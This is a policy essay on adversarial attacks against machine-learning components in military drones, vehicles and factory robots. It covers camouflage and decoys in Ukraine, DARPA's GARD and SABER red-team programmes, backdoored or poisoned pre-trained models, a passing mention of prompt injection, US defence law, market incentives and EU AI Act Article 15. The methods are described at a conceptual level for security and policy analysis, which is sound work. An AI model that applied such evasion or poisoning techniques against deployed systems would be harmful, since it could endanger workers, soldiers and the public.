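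A printed patch does not affect imaging radar, which works at night and through vegetation. An enemy can instead use corner reflectors, cheap shapes that appear as bright spots in the radar image. In a simulation, putting reflectors on vehicles cut a detection model's score, which measures both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly, from 57% to 32%. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56%. The bright spots would also draw attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

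Researchers tested whether an enemy could disguise who is speaking on intercepted radio. A speaker-recognition model identified 82% of Mandarin recordings correctly. A calculated, almost inaudible disturbance reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the calculated disturbance was designed to fool transcription software. That disturbance also stopped working when transmitted over a real radio. But other researchers had by then developed a method that succeeded over the air in 70–100% of laboratory tests, and Zhang and colleagues thought that attacks on speech systems could be approaching practical use.

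They recommend combining several kinds of sensor, but not by simple majority vote. In the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a vote would have given the wrong result. Overall, they judge that attacks meant to hide objects threaten the US military less than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective methods.

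This is good evidence about surveillance from a distance, but weaker evidence about attack drones, which end their flight well within the 100 feet at which the patches worked. The study also leaves out decoys and attacks delivered through a computer network. The second omission is large because, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than calculated adversarial inputs, provided the attacker has access. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, probably most, adversarial attacks, and recommends that the US Air Force also attack the AI component itself during testing.

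### Stripes and inflatable tanks

The war in Ukraine may offer the clearest case of soldiers trying to fool machine learning systems. Since late May 2026, Russian supply trucks have appeared with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* cites pro-Russian bloggers who say the paint should deceive the automatic tracking of Ukrainian drones. One of them names the Hornet, an American-made drone that uses AI to help with targeting in the last phase of its flight. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, also infers that the paint is aimed at machine vision. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* notes that photographs of the trucks surfaced as Ukraine expanded its strikes on Russian supply routes.

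Painting stripes on a vehicle is evasion without gradients, and it requires no knowledge of the model. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) quotes Todd Humphreys, a researcher at the University of Texas, who told reporters that the paint might work because it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the images on which developers trained the model. The photographs and the bloggers' statements suggest that Russian units expect the stripes to help, but they don't show that drones miss more often. People still fly most of the drones, as UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) points out, and a pilot who sees a striped truck will know what it is.

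Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Zhang and colleagues, taking the electronic warfare of the Second World War as their model, expect both sides in such a contest to suffer failures and the side that reacts faster to gain the advantage. Developing a countermeasure may take days or weeks and distributing the new software hours, but noticing the attack can take any length of time, because a model that overlooks a target raises no alarm. A pattern less conspicuous than the bold stripes bloggers photographed might work for months.

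Decoys create the opposite error. United24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* describes inflatable vehicles, many with built-in heat sources, that closely resemble real ones on thermal sensors. Soldiers can set most of them up within minutes. The Belfer Center notes that the Allies used inflatable tanks to mislead German reconnaissance before D-Day. A good decoy fools people as well as models, so better training alone won't solve the problem. The deceived army needs a different sensor or a closer look.

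### Errors that need no enemy

Machine learning components and the people who use them can also fail without being attacked. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Both figures come from *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

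None of the reported causes involves an attacker, so stronger defences against adversarial attacks would not have removed them. The case still matters for security because staff who act on their own outdated data without checking it would probably also act on false data planted by an enemy.

### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on attacks against learned components, with very different rules on openness. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences that work against broad categories of attack, because existing ones tended to stop only the attack they were designed for. Participants including IBM, MITRE and Google Research released much of their work publicly. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed for defences, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of images for testing physical patches. MeriTalk quotes the programme's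 manager on "taking a page from cryptography", where researchers publish methods so that others can try to break them. DARPA handed some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending.

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes the second programme, states that nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. SABER therefore pays for a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack existing military systems in the field.

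Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, lists eight points of attack. They range from the surroundings that a vehicle films for its training data, through its sensors, data links and databases, to the finished model. The red team may combine physical objects, calculated inputs, hacking and jamming, as long as they affect the AI. It first attacks a ground vehicle that navigates rough terrain on its own, then a small helicopter-type drone. Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments. The main measure is average speed for the ground vehicle and the share of missions completed for the drone.

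Bastian scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (w₁P + w₂T + w₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights add up to one. The final experiment should raise R 40% above its starting value. Suppose the weights are equal, T and C both start at 1, and the attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 12, so P is 0.6. The red team could reach the goal by cutting time and cost by about 37% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. R therefore measures how efficient the attackers have become, and only indirectly how vulnerable the vehicle is.

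DARPA had planned to begin SABER in early November 2025. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May 2026, so its work could continue into 2028. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. Both contracts are small, given that DARPA calls the risk largely unknown.

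A third programme, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), invites universities to work on adversarial robustness and other problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that training data from the internet is clean, so it wants methods that limit the damage from corrupted data. It also wants military models to learn continuously in the field, and argues that the benefits outweigh the risks. Continuous learning would help against zebra stripes, which reward quick learning, but it would also let the enemy poison the model, because the enemy decides what the model sees.

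### Rules for armies and their suppliers

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that states or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition system to a port operator, the Act covers that civilian use.

In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, the allies committed themselves to testing the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life, and to protecting it from manipulation and sabotage. This is a political commitment that NATO cannot enforce with fines. Some national rules are firmer. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, as revised in 2023, requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A striped truck would count as a countermeasure. But the directive doesn't apply to a model that only sorts satellite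 pictures for analysts, because it covers only weapons.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the US defence act for 2026, gave the Secretary of Defense until 16 June 2026 to develop and implement a security policy for all AI that the department uses. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, testing and monitoring, and staff training. The Secretary also had to review current practice and report to the armed services committees of both houses by 31 August. Both deadlines have passed. Congress did not require the department to publish the report, so outsiders may have little chance to judge it.

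Section 1512 lists seven threats, including model tampering, prompt injection, model extraction and supply chain attacks. Most are threats to the model as software. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention patches, camouflage or decoys, which an enemy can use without touching a computer. The department could satisfy the wording with a policy that barely deals with these methods.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the U.S. Defense Department. The framework must cover data poisoning, adversarial tampering, theft and insider threats, and the department must then write these practices into its procurement rules. The department must also give priority to the most capable systems, which would most interest hackers, and weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI development. Large language models fit that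 priority better than the small vision model on a drone, although the framework must also account for how much damage tampering could do.

*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that section 1513 requires a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026 but sets no deadline for the framework itself. Congress wanted the department to build the framework, as far as feasible, onto existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025.

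That foundation is now uncertain. Starting on 10 November 2026, CMMC's second phase would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors comply (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). The Pentagon suspended the phase in July and set up a task force to review the whole programme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses and that over half favoured the pause. Small and medium-sized firms had complained about the cost. Until the review ends, the department relies on contractors' self-assessments and selected government checks.

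The suspension doesn't cancel section 1513, and the department can still write AI security into its procurement rules without CMMC. But for now it has lost the outside assessors who could have checked whether an AI supplier does what it promises. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also criticised CMMC for checking companies at a single point in time and for concentrating on data. Both criticisms apply especially to learned components. A model can change each time it is retrained, and a supplier that guards its files perfectly may still deliver a model that a painted truck can fool.

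Other parts of the act may help. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1533, which creates a team to set standards for the performance, testing and security of the department's AI models. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. A Senate bill that Vincent describes would go further by requiring AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to report serious security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and material weaknesses in a model within seven days of recognising that they are material. The bill had not become law when Vincent wrote about it in October.

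### The value of an undisclosed weakness

All these duties rest on the assumption that governments want to fix the weaknesses they find. A government that discovers how to blind a drone's camera could warn the makers of such cameras or save the method for use against an enemy's drones, but it may not be able to do both. Zhang and colleagues observe that such an attack works only once if the other side discovers it, because developers can easily train against a known example. Since attacks often transfer between models, warning a civilian manufacturer could also deprive the military of a weapon.

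SABER's documents support the suspicion. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told applicants that the programme was "not interested in defense" and that making the tested systems more robust was outside its scope. It said that attacks on hostile drones that use AI were "certainly within scope". The programme is classified as Secret, and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA expects to pass the results to organisations including US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations as well as defending networks.

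Most of this also has an innocent explanation. A red team's job is to attack, and DARPA promised to share what it learns with the teams whose vehicles it tests. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is also due to receive the results. The secrecy proves little, because even a purely defensive programme would be reckless to publish the weaknesses of vehicles that soldiers may soon use. The answer about hostile drones does show that offence was part of the plan, but not that the US government has withheld a remedy from anyone.

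Undisclosed attacks are not always against the public interest. The Belfer Center notes that people under autocratic governments could use them to protect themselves from AI surveillance.

The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to tell the maker about an ordinary software flaw or keep the flaw for its own use. The main reason to tell the maker is that the flaw might then be patched. Officials could argue that disclosure achieves less for a learned component, because the maker can train it against one pattern but can't remove the general weakness. But a government that keeps such a weakness secret can't count on its enemies not finding it. In RAND's first test, an attacker who knew nothing about the model did almost as much damage as one who knew everything.

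One partial solution, suggested by GARD, is to publish the methods for testing models and keep secret only the attacks on particular enemy systems. The decision is harder when enemy drones share a weakness with ambulances or delivery vans at home. An agency that wants to exploit the weakness should not decide alone whether to tell the makers of those vehicles.

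## Why might companies not secure these systems on their own?

Companies may not secure these systems on their own because protection costs money and most of the harm from an attack may fall on other people. A government, by contrast, may leave a weakness unrepaired because it hopes to exploit it.

In a purely illustrative case, a company sells the camera model from the robot cell to several hundred factories. Spending $2 million a year on regular attack tests and a second kind of sensor would cut the yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 0.5%. A successful attack would cost society $400 million in injuries, halted production and repairs. The company would bear $50 million of this through recalls, refunds and lost customers, and the factories, their workers and the public would bear the rest.

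The measure reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points. That is worth 0.015 × $50 million, or $0.75 million a year, to the company, so it declines to spend $2 million on it. Society would save 0.015 × $400 million, or $6 million, three times the cost. The company would have a financial reason to buy the measure only if it bore at least $133 million of the harm, a third of the total.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they call a case like this a market failure. But the result depends on how likely an attack is. The table assumes that the measure always removes three quarters of the risk.

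| Yearly chance of an attack without the measure | Company saves | Society saves | Who gains from spending $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $0.15 million | $1.2 million | Nobody |
| 2% | $0.75 million | $6 million | Society, but not the company |
| 6% | $2.25 million | $18 million | Both |

The measure is worth its cost to society but not to the company when the yearly chance of an attack is between about 0.7% and 5.3%. Below that range, forcing the company to act would waste money. Researchers have documented no confirmed malicious attack on a safety-critical learned component, so a sceptic can argue that the first row is the realistic one. A supporter of rules can reply that an attack on every factory at once might cost far more than $400 million. If it cost $2 billion, the measure would save society $6 million a year even in the first row.

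### Why the company's share of the harm stays small

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Adversarial attacks are often hard to trace. *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the European think tank interface, says it might be impossible to prove who put patches on a street to misdirect passing cars, and hard to tell an attack from a developer's mistake. A victim who can't show that an attack took place will struggle to hold anyone responsible.

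Security spending also affects other companies. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017) cites the standard result that companies invest too little when their spending also protects others, and too much when it harms others. Both effects can occur with machine learning systems. A factory that protects its own cameras may merely divert the attacker to another factory. A data supplier that removes poisoned images protects every model trained on the data, but may not be able to charge everyone who benefits. Companies are therefore most likely to underinvest in securing data and models that many products share.

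Buyers can't easily push companies to secure these systems, because they can't tell how secure a product is. A factory manager can compare two camera models by price and accuracy, but not by how hard they are to fool. Since adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, the more secure product may look worse in a trial. A provider that spends money on security therefore has trouble charging for it.

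Securing a machine learning system takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* cites IBM's 2025 conclusion that organisations were neglecting AI security and oversight for the sake of "do-it-now AI adoption".

Competition can also have the opposite effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analysed a market in which one provider supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider first chooses how much safety training to pay for, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much training to add before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties. More training data makes accidents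 rarer, though each addition helps less than the one before.

Under these assumptions, the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its fees don't reflect the full value of its spending to everyone else. Tsoy counts only the accident costs that fall on the firms, so including harm to outsiders would increase any shortfall in the provider's spending.

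This work is theoretical and deals with errors such as unqualified advice, not catastrophes. It also treats failures as accidents. An attacker searches for whatever failures remain, so the risk of an attack may not fall as smoothly as the accident rate. But the result about the provider matters for security because many products can be built on one pre-trained model. If that model has a backdoor, all of them may inherit it, and interface warns that one compromised model can set off wrong decisions in other models that rely on it.

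There is little direct evidence on any of this. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of studies of safety investment in the AI market, and based its concern on economic theory and research in other fields.

### What companies do

For Microsoft's *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), the best-known early survey, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in sensitive fields such as health care, banking and government. All 28 considered AI security important to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to deal with adversarial attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. One analyst worried far more about phishing and malware, and considered attacks on models "futuristic".

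Only two of the organisations built their systems from scratch. The others used ready-made toolkits or bought machine learning as a service. Many security analysts assumed that the big companies behind the toolkits had already tested them against adversarial attacks, and one customer of a ready-made service expected its provider to supply robust algorithms. If Tsoy is right, these organisations were relying on providers that may have too little reason to secure their products.

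The survey is now dated and offers little evidence about vehicles. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most. None chose physical adversarial examples, which may be because none of the organisations surveyed made cars or drones.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 139 practitioners, found that the amount of defence depended on whether an organisation had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is a sensible way to allocate a security budget when attacks are visible, but it works badly against a backdoor, which an organisation may not notice until the attacker uses it.

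The people who build models may also not be the ones who worry about attacks on them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which concern about attacks was associated with a background in security, but not with one in machine learning. That sample is too small to settle the question, but the paper also cites an interview study of 72 participants, which concluded that practitioners prioritized functionality and gave security little attention.

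The newest surveys are larger, but their findings differ. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64%. Some 40% of organisations review their tools periodically, 24% review them only once, and roughly a third have no process. The Forum surveyed 804 qualified respondents between August and October 2025.

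Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 38% of organisations in the latest edition of IBM's yearly data breach study required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier. Only 40% used access controls on AI models and data. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, compared with 97% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025).

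The samples may explain much of the disagreement. IBM's study includes only organisations that had already suffered a data breach, and these may be less careful than most. The World Economic Forum relied on respondents' own accounts. A process for assessing "AI tools" may also include checking whether a chatbot leaks documents but not whether a patterned jacket can hide a worker. Neither survey singles out learned components in vehicles, machinery or medical devices. Still, the missing access controls are hard to excuse, because adding them is ordinary security work that requires no progress in machine learning.

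### What an attack might cost

IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) found that more than 20% of organisations reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, up from 13% in 2025. The most common causes were in the surrounding systems, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. Data breaches of any kind cost an average of $4.99 million, and $5.2 million in the energy industry. IBM sponsored the study and sells security services, so it benefits if the figures alarm people.

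These averages cover stolen or exposed data, not injuries or wrecked machinery. If a company used $5 million, the best-documented figure available, as its estimate of the loss, it would value the measure in the worked example at just $75,000 a year.

Physical sabotage through computers does occur. The World Economic Forum reports that hackers opened a floodgate at a Norwegian hydropower dam in April 2025, releasing 500 litres of water per second for four hours. The Forum does not mention AI or give a cost. Recalls and plant shutdowns would better indicate what an adversarial attack on a machine learning system might cost, but without a confirmed attack there are no such costs to examine.

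Insurers have little loss history to use in pricing the risk, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. Ordinary liability policies long covered losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers worry that one error can repeat many times. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes a whole defective run, which leads to thousands of identical claims. An attack that works on every copy of a model could also cause many similar claims, at a time the attacker chooses.

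In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three, two of which exclude bodily injury and property damage. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, did not know in July how many insurers had adopted them. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the filings on generative AI, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. The association cautions that an insurer may file a form and never use it. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies explicitly.

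The American exclusions may not even apply to most safety-critical systems. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers trained models that can "create content or responses". The camera model produces a score rather than text or pictures, but an insurer could argue that a score is a response. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

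Insurance Journal adds that most AI lawsuits so far have been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. So while the exclusions are good evidence that insurers find AI hard to price, they are very weak evidence that attacks on safety-critical systems are likely or expensive.

If insurers could price the risk, they could do some of a regulator's work by charging more to companies with weak security. Excluding the risk from coverage removes that pressure, although it also leaves the company to pay its own losses in full. In the worked example, those losses are $50 million, still far below the $133 million at which the company would act.

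### Proposals for compulsory security

Marcus Comiter, who wrote the 2019 Belfer Center study, made the most detailed early proposal. His "AI Security Compliance" has three stages and is modelled on the PCI rules, which businesses must follow when they handle card payments.

In the planning stage, an organisation would carry out a suitability test before building a system. The organisation would consider what the AI adds, how easy an attack would be, how much damage it would do, what would be lost by not using AI, and whether a good alternative exists. It could then choose full autonomy, human oversight or no AI. Comiter also wanted organisations or regulators to test systems already in use, and to take some of the most vulnerable offline until they were updated.

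In his first example, a social network's filter for extremist content would pass, because an attack would at worst leave the network as it would be without the filter, and people can't check that much material by hand. In his second, a military system that identifies enemy aircraft by their radar signatures might fail, because the enemy owns the aircraft and can collect the same data to design an attack, however well the other side guards its files. By the same reasoning, the robot cell would do better with a light curtain than without one.

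The second stage is building and running the system. Organisations would have to protect training data and models as carefully as passwords, and share data only for good reason. They would also watch for signs that someone is preparing an attack, such as a user sending the same picture a hundred times.

The third stage deals with attacks that succeed. Each organisation would write a response plan, which for road signs would include sending police officers at once. It would also keep a map of which systems share data or models, so that if a pre-trained model turned out to have a backdoor, it could immediately see which of its products were affected. This part of the proposal best addresses the problem of many products relying on one model.

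The programme would have been compulsory for government systems, their suppliers and high-risk private uses, and voluntary elsewhere. Comiter counted self-driving cars and content filters as high-risk. He allowed waivers for government systems where an attack would have no effect. Since no company can rule out every attack, regulators would have required reasonable efforts and could have been more lenient with a company that had carried out its suitability test in good faith.

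This only partly solves the economic problem. The company in the worked example could run the test honestly, find that the measure would save society $6 million a year, and still not buy it. Comiter gave regulators a mainly supporting role in these tests, though he wanted them to write specific tests and metrics for areas that need closer oversight. Unless a regulator also decides how much risk is acceptable, the company's incentives stay much the same. The test would at least leave a written estimate that an auditor could examine.

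Brookings' *How to improve cybersecurity for artificial intelligence* proposes a larger role for outsiders. Developers would document how they trained and tested their models, and auditors, probably private ones, would attack the models to look for weaknesses. Governments would require certificates for the AI they buy, and developers who fell short of a minimum standard would be liable for the damage. An outside audit would also give buyers information about security they can't get themselves.

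### The case against compulsion

Critics of such rules can cite the European Commission, which wrote in its impact assessment for the AI Act that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works" (quoted by Nolte and colleagues). A carmaker whose cars regularly drove past stop signs, for example, would soon lose its customers. The Commission still wanted binding requirements "so that substandard operators need to improve their procedures".

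The case for rules is stronger for security than the Commission's answer suggests. That answer makes sense for defects that show up in daily use, where a rule mainly affects the worst companies. But the Commission's concession concerned accuracy and robustness, and Nolte and colleagues read robustness in the AI Act as being about accidental causes. A camera model can work well for every customer and still fail the first time someone attacks it, so customer satisfaction is not evidence of security. A company that is not substandard can also leave society worse off, as the one in the worked example does even though it calculates correctly.

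Another objection is that compliance becomes paperwork. A company that has to show an inspector a response plan will write one, whether or not its staff could carry it out. A certificate also goes out of date when the provider retrains the model, a weakness shared by the Pentagon's scheme for contractors. Inspectors could attack the system themselves instead of reviewing documents, but this costs more and requires skills that few of them may have.

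Fixed rules also become outdated. Adaptive attacks have beaten many defences, and a regulator who had required one of them would have forced companies to pay for protection that didn't work. Comiter conceded that the technology changes quickly, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous uses. A regulator can also set goals, such as "reasonable efforts", and let companies choose the technique. Such goals last longer, but they are vague and harder to check, so companies can probably satisfy them with paperwork alone.

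Small companies would find the cost hardest to bear. If the $2 million measure costs every company the same, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion and 20% at one with sales of $10 million. Fatima points out in the paper *Safeguarding AI* that new companies are also more vulnerable, because they have less to spend on security and depend on data from others. Fatima, who wrote the paper for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, recommends supporting these companies and using voluntary frameworks, and warns against "hindering innovation through excessive precaution".

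The same facts can also be a reason not to exempt small companies. If their products are easier to attack, an exemption leaves out the products that most need protection, and a robot arm can injure a worker just as badly when its maker is small. Instead of exempting these companies, governments could lower their costs, for example by publishing free testing tools, as DARPA did with GARD.

The most serious objection is that delay can cause deaths. Suppose a new braking system would prevent 200 deaths a year and a compulsory security review delays it by six months. About 100 people would die whom the system would have saved. To be justified by lives saved alone, the review would have to prevent attacks that would kill more than 100 people over the product's lifetime. Comiter's suitability test accounts for this by including the harm of not using AI, but a regulator may be tempted to ignore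 that harm, since the public will blame it for an attack and not for a crash that an unapproved product would have prevented.

Economic theory offers some support for the worry that companies will not secure these systems on their own. Tsoy finds that minimum standards raise spending on safety, but that strict ones reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy also discusses an earlier analysis in which weak rules lowered spending, but this effect disappears under Tsoy's assumptions about competition and bargaining. Because the result changes so easily with the assumptions, it is a poor guide to how strict a rule should be.

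However, some security duties don't cause long delays. A company can add access controls, encryption and monitoring without redesigning its model, and IBM's figures suggest that many organisations still lack the first two. The argument about lives lost to delay applies mainly to duties that require long testing or a new model before launch.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models a "regulatory market", in which private regulators compete to supervise AI companies on the government's behalf, and finds that the value of this supervision depends on the size of the risk. When harm to outsiders reached, for example, 20% of the benefit to society of having new AI as soon as possible, supervision clearly improved welfare and overregulation was no longer an important concern. When the risks were small compared with the benefits, supervision seemed unnecessary. This supports Comiter's distinction between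 high-risk uses and the rest, but regulators will have few reliable figures to help them decide where to draw the line.

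## What does European law require of high-risk systems?

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on the product it belongs to or the purpose it serves, regardless of how likely an attack is. Article 15 requires the provider to make such a system accurate, robust and secure, and Article 26 sets duties for the operator. None of these duties applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also moved machinery, including the robot cell, to a separate law.

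### What Article 15 demands

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The Act does not define "appropriate", so a provider can't tell from the law alone whether a camera model that withstands, say, 80% of known attacks is good enough.

Paragraph 2 instructs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measuring methods for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity. Under paragraph 3, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for. A factory manager choosing between two camera models would therefore know something about how hard each is to fool. But without a common measure, the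 two providers could test against different attacks and both report good results.

Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as steam on the lens. The provider may use backups and fail-safe plans to deal with them. If the system keeps learning while in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs distort what it learns next.

Paragraph 5 requires a high-risk system to be "resilient" against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws".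 The table shows how these requirements could apply to the robot cell.

| Task | Doctored training pictures | A jacket that hides its wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept pictures only from known factories | Train the model on attacked pictures |
| Detect | Compare the new model with the old one on a closely guarded set of pictures | Compare the camera with a different kind of sensor |
| Respond | Withdraw the new model | Stop the arm |
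| Resolve | Remove the doctored pictures and retrain | Retrain on pictures of the jacket |
| Control | Never let the model alone decide whether the arm may move | Limit the arm's speed, so that a miss does less harm |

Prompt injection is not on the list, though an instruction hidden in a maintenance report could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is a more difficult limit, because an employee who has permission to retrain the camera model and deliberately trains it to ignore crouching workers is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party.

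### Problems with the wording

Nolte and colleagues found several weaknesses in this text. One is that the Act regulates whole systems, whose resilience can't be inferred from the resilience of a model alone. Suppose an attack fools each of two cameras half the time, and the arm keeps moving only if the attack fools both. The attack succeeds 25% of the time if the cameras fail independently, but 50% of the time if the same patterns always fool both. Testing either model alone would give the same result in both cases. The system's boundary also matters, because a provider that sells only the camera and its model can't count on a light curtain that the integrator may never install.

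A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults, but only "resilient" against attacks. The wording for attacks could set a lower standard, or a stricter one that makes no allowance for what is technically possible. The lower standard fits the text better, since the next sentence requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. It's also the only one a provider could meet, because no known defence stops every attack. But it's odd that the law should demand less resilience against deliberate attacks than against faults.

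The Act does not define "model flaws". Everything else on the list is an attack, whereas a flaw is a property of the model. If the term covers every weakness an attacker could exploit, the rest of the list is unnecessary. If it covers only mistakes in building the model, it may leave out adversarial weaknesses in a model that the provider built correctly.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 calls for "technical and organisational measures", while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Many protections against poisoning are organisational, such as vetting data suppliers and deciding who may start a retraining run.

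The list applies only to "AI specific vulnerabilities", which the Act doesn't define either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a weakness is not specific to AI if it would remain after replacing the AI model with conventional software. By this test, tampering with CT scans on an unencrypted hospital network is clearly not specific to AI, because any program that reads the scans would receive false ones. Prompt injection clearly is, since conventional software doesn't follow instructions in a maintenance report. The jacket is harder to classify because a different jacket might fool a hand-written program that recognises people by their outline, so the answer depends on which replacement one imagines. The provider has to make the system resilient in either case, but the answer may decide which technical standard covers the weakness.

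### What operators and suppliers must do

Article 26 requires the operator to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The operator must also assign competent people to oversee the system, check that any input data under its control suits the purpose, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers before introducing a high-risk system at their workplace.

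The Act doesn't oblige the operator to test the system by attacking it or to look for backdoors. What the operator must do for security therefore depends largely on the provider's instructions. For example, the factory has to enforce a ban on patterned jackets near the arm if the instructions include one, but if they don't mention clothing, its staff may never consider it.

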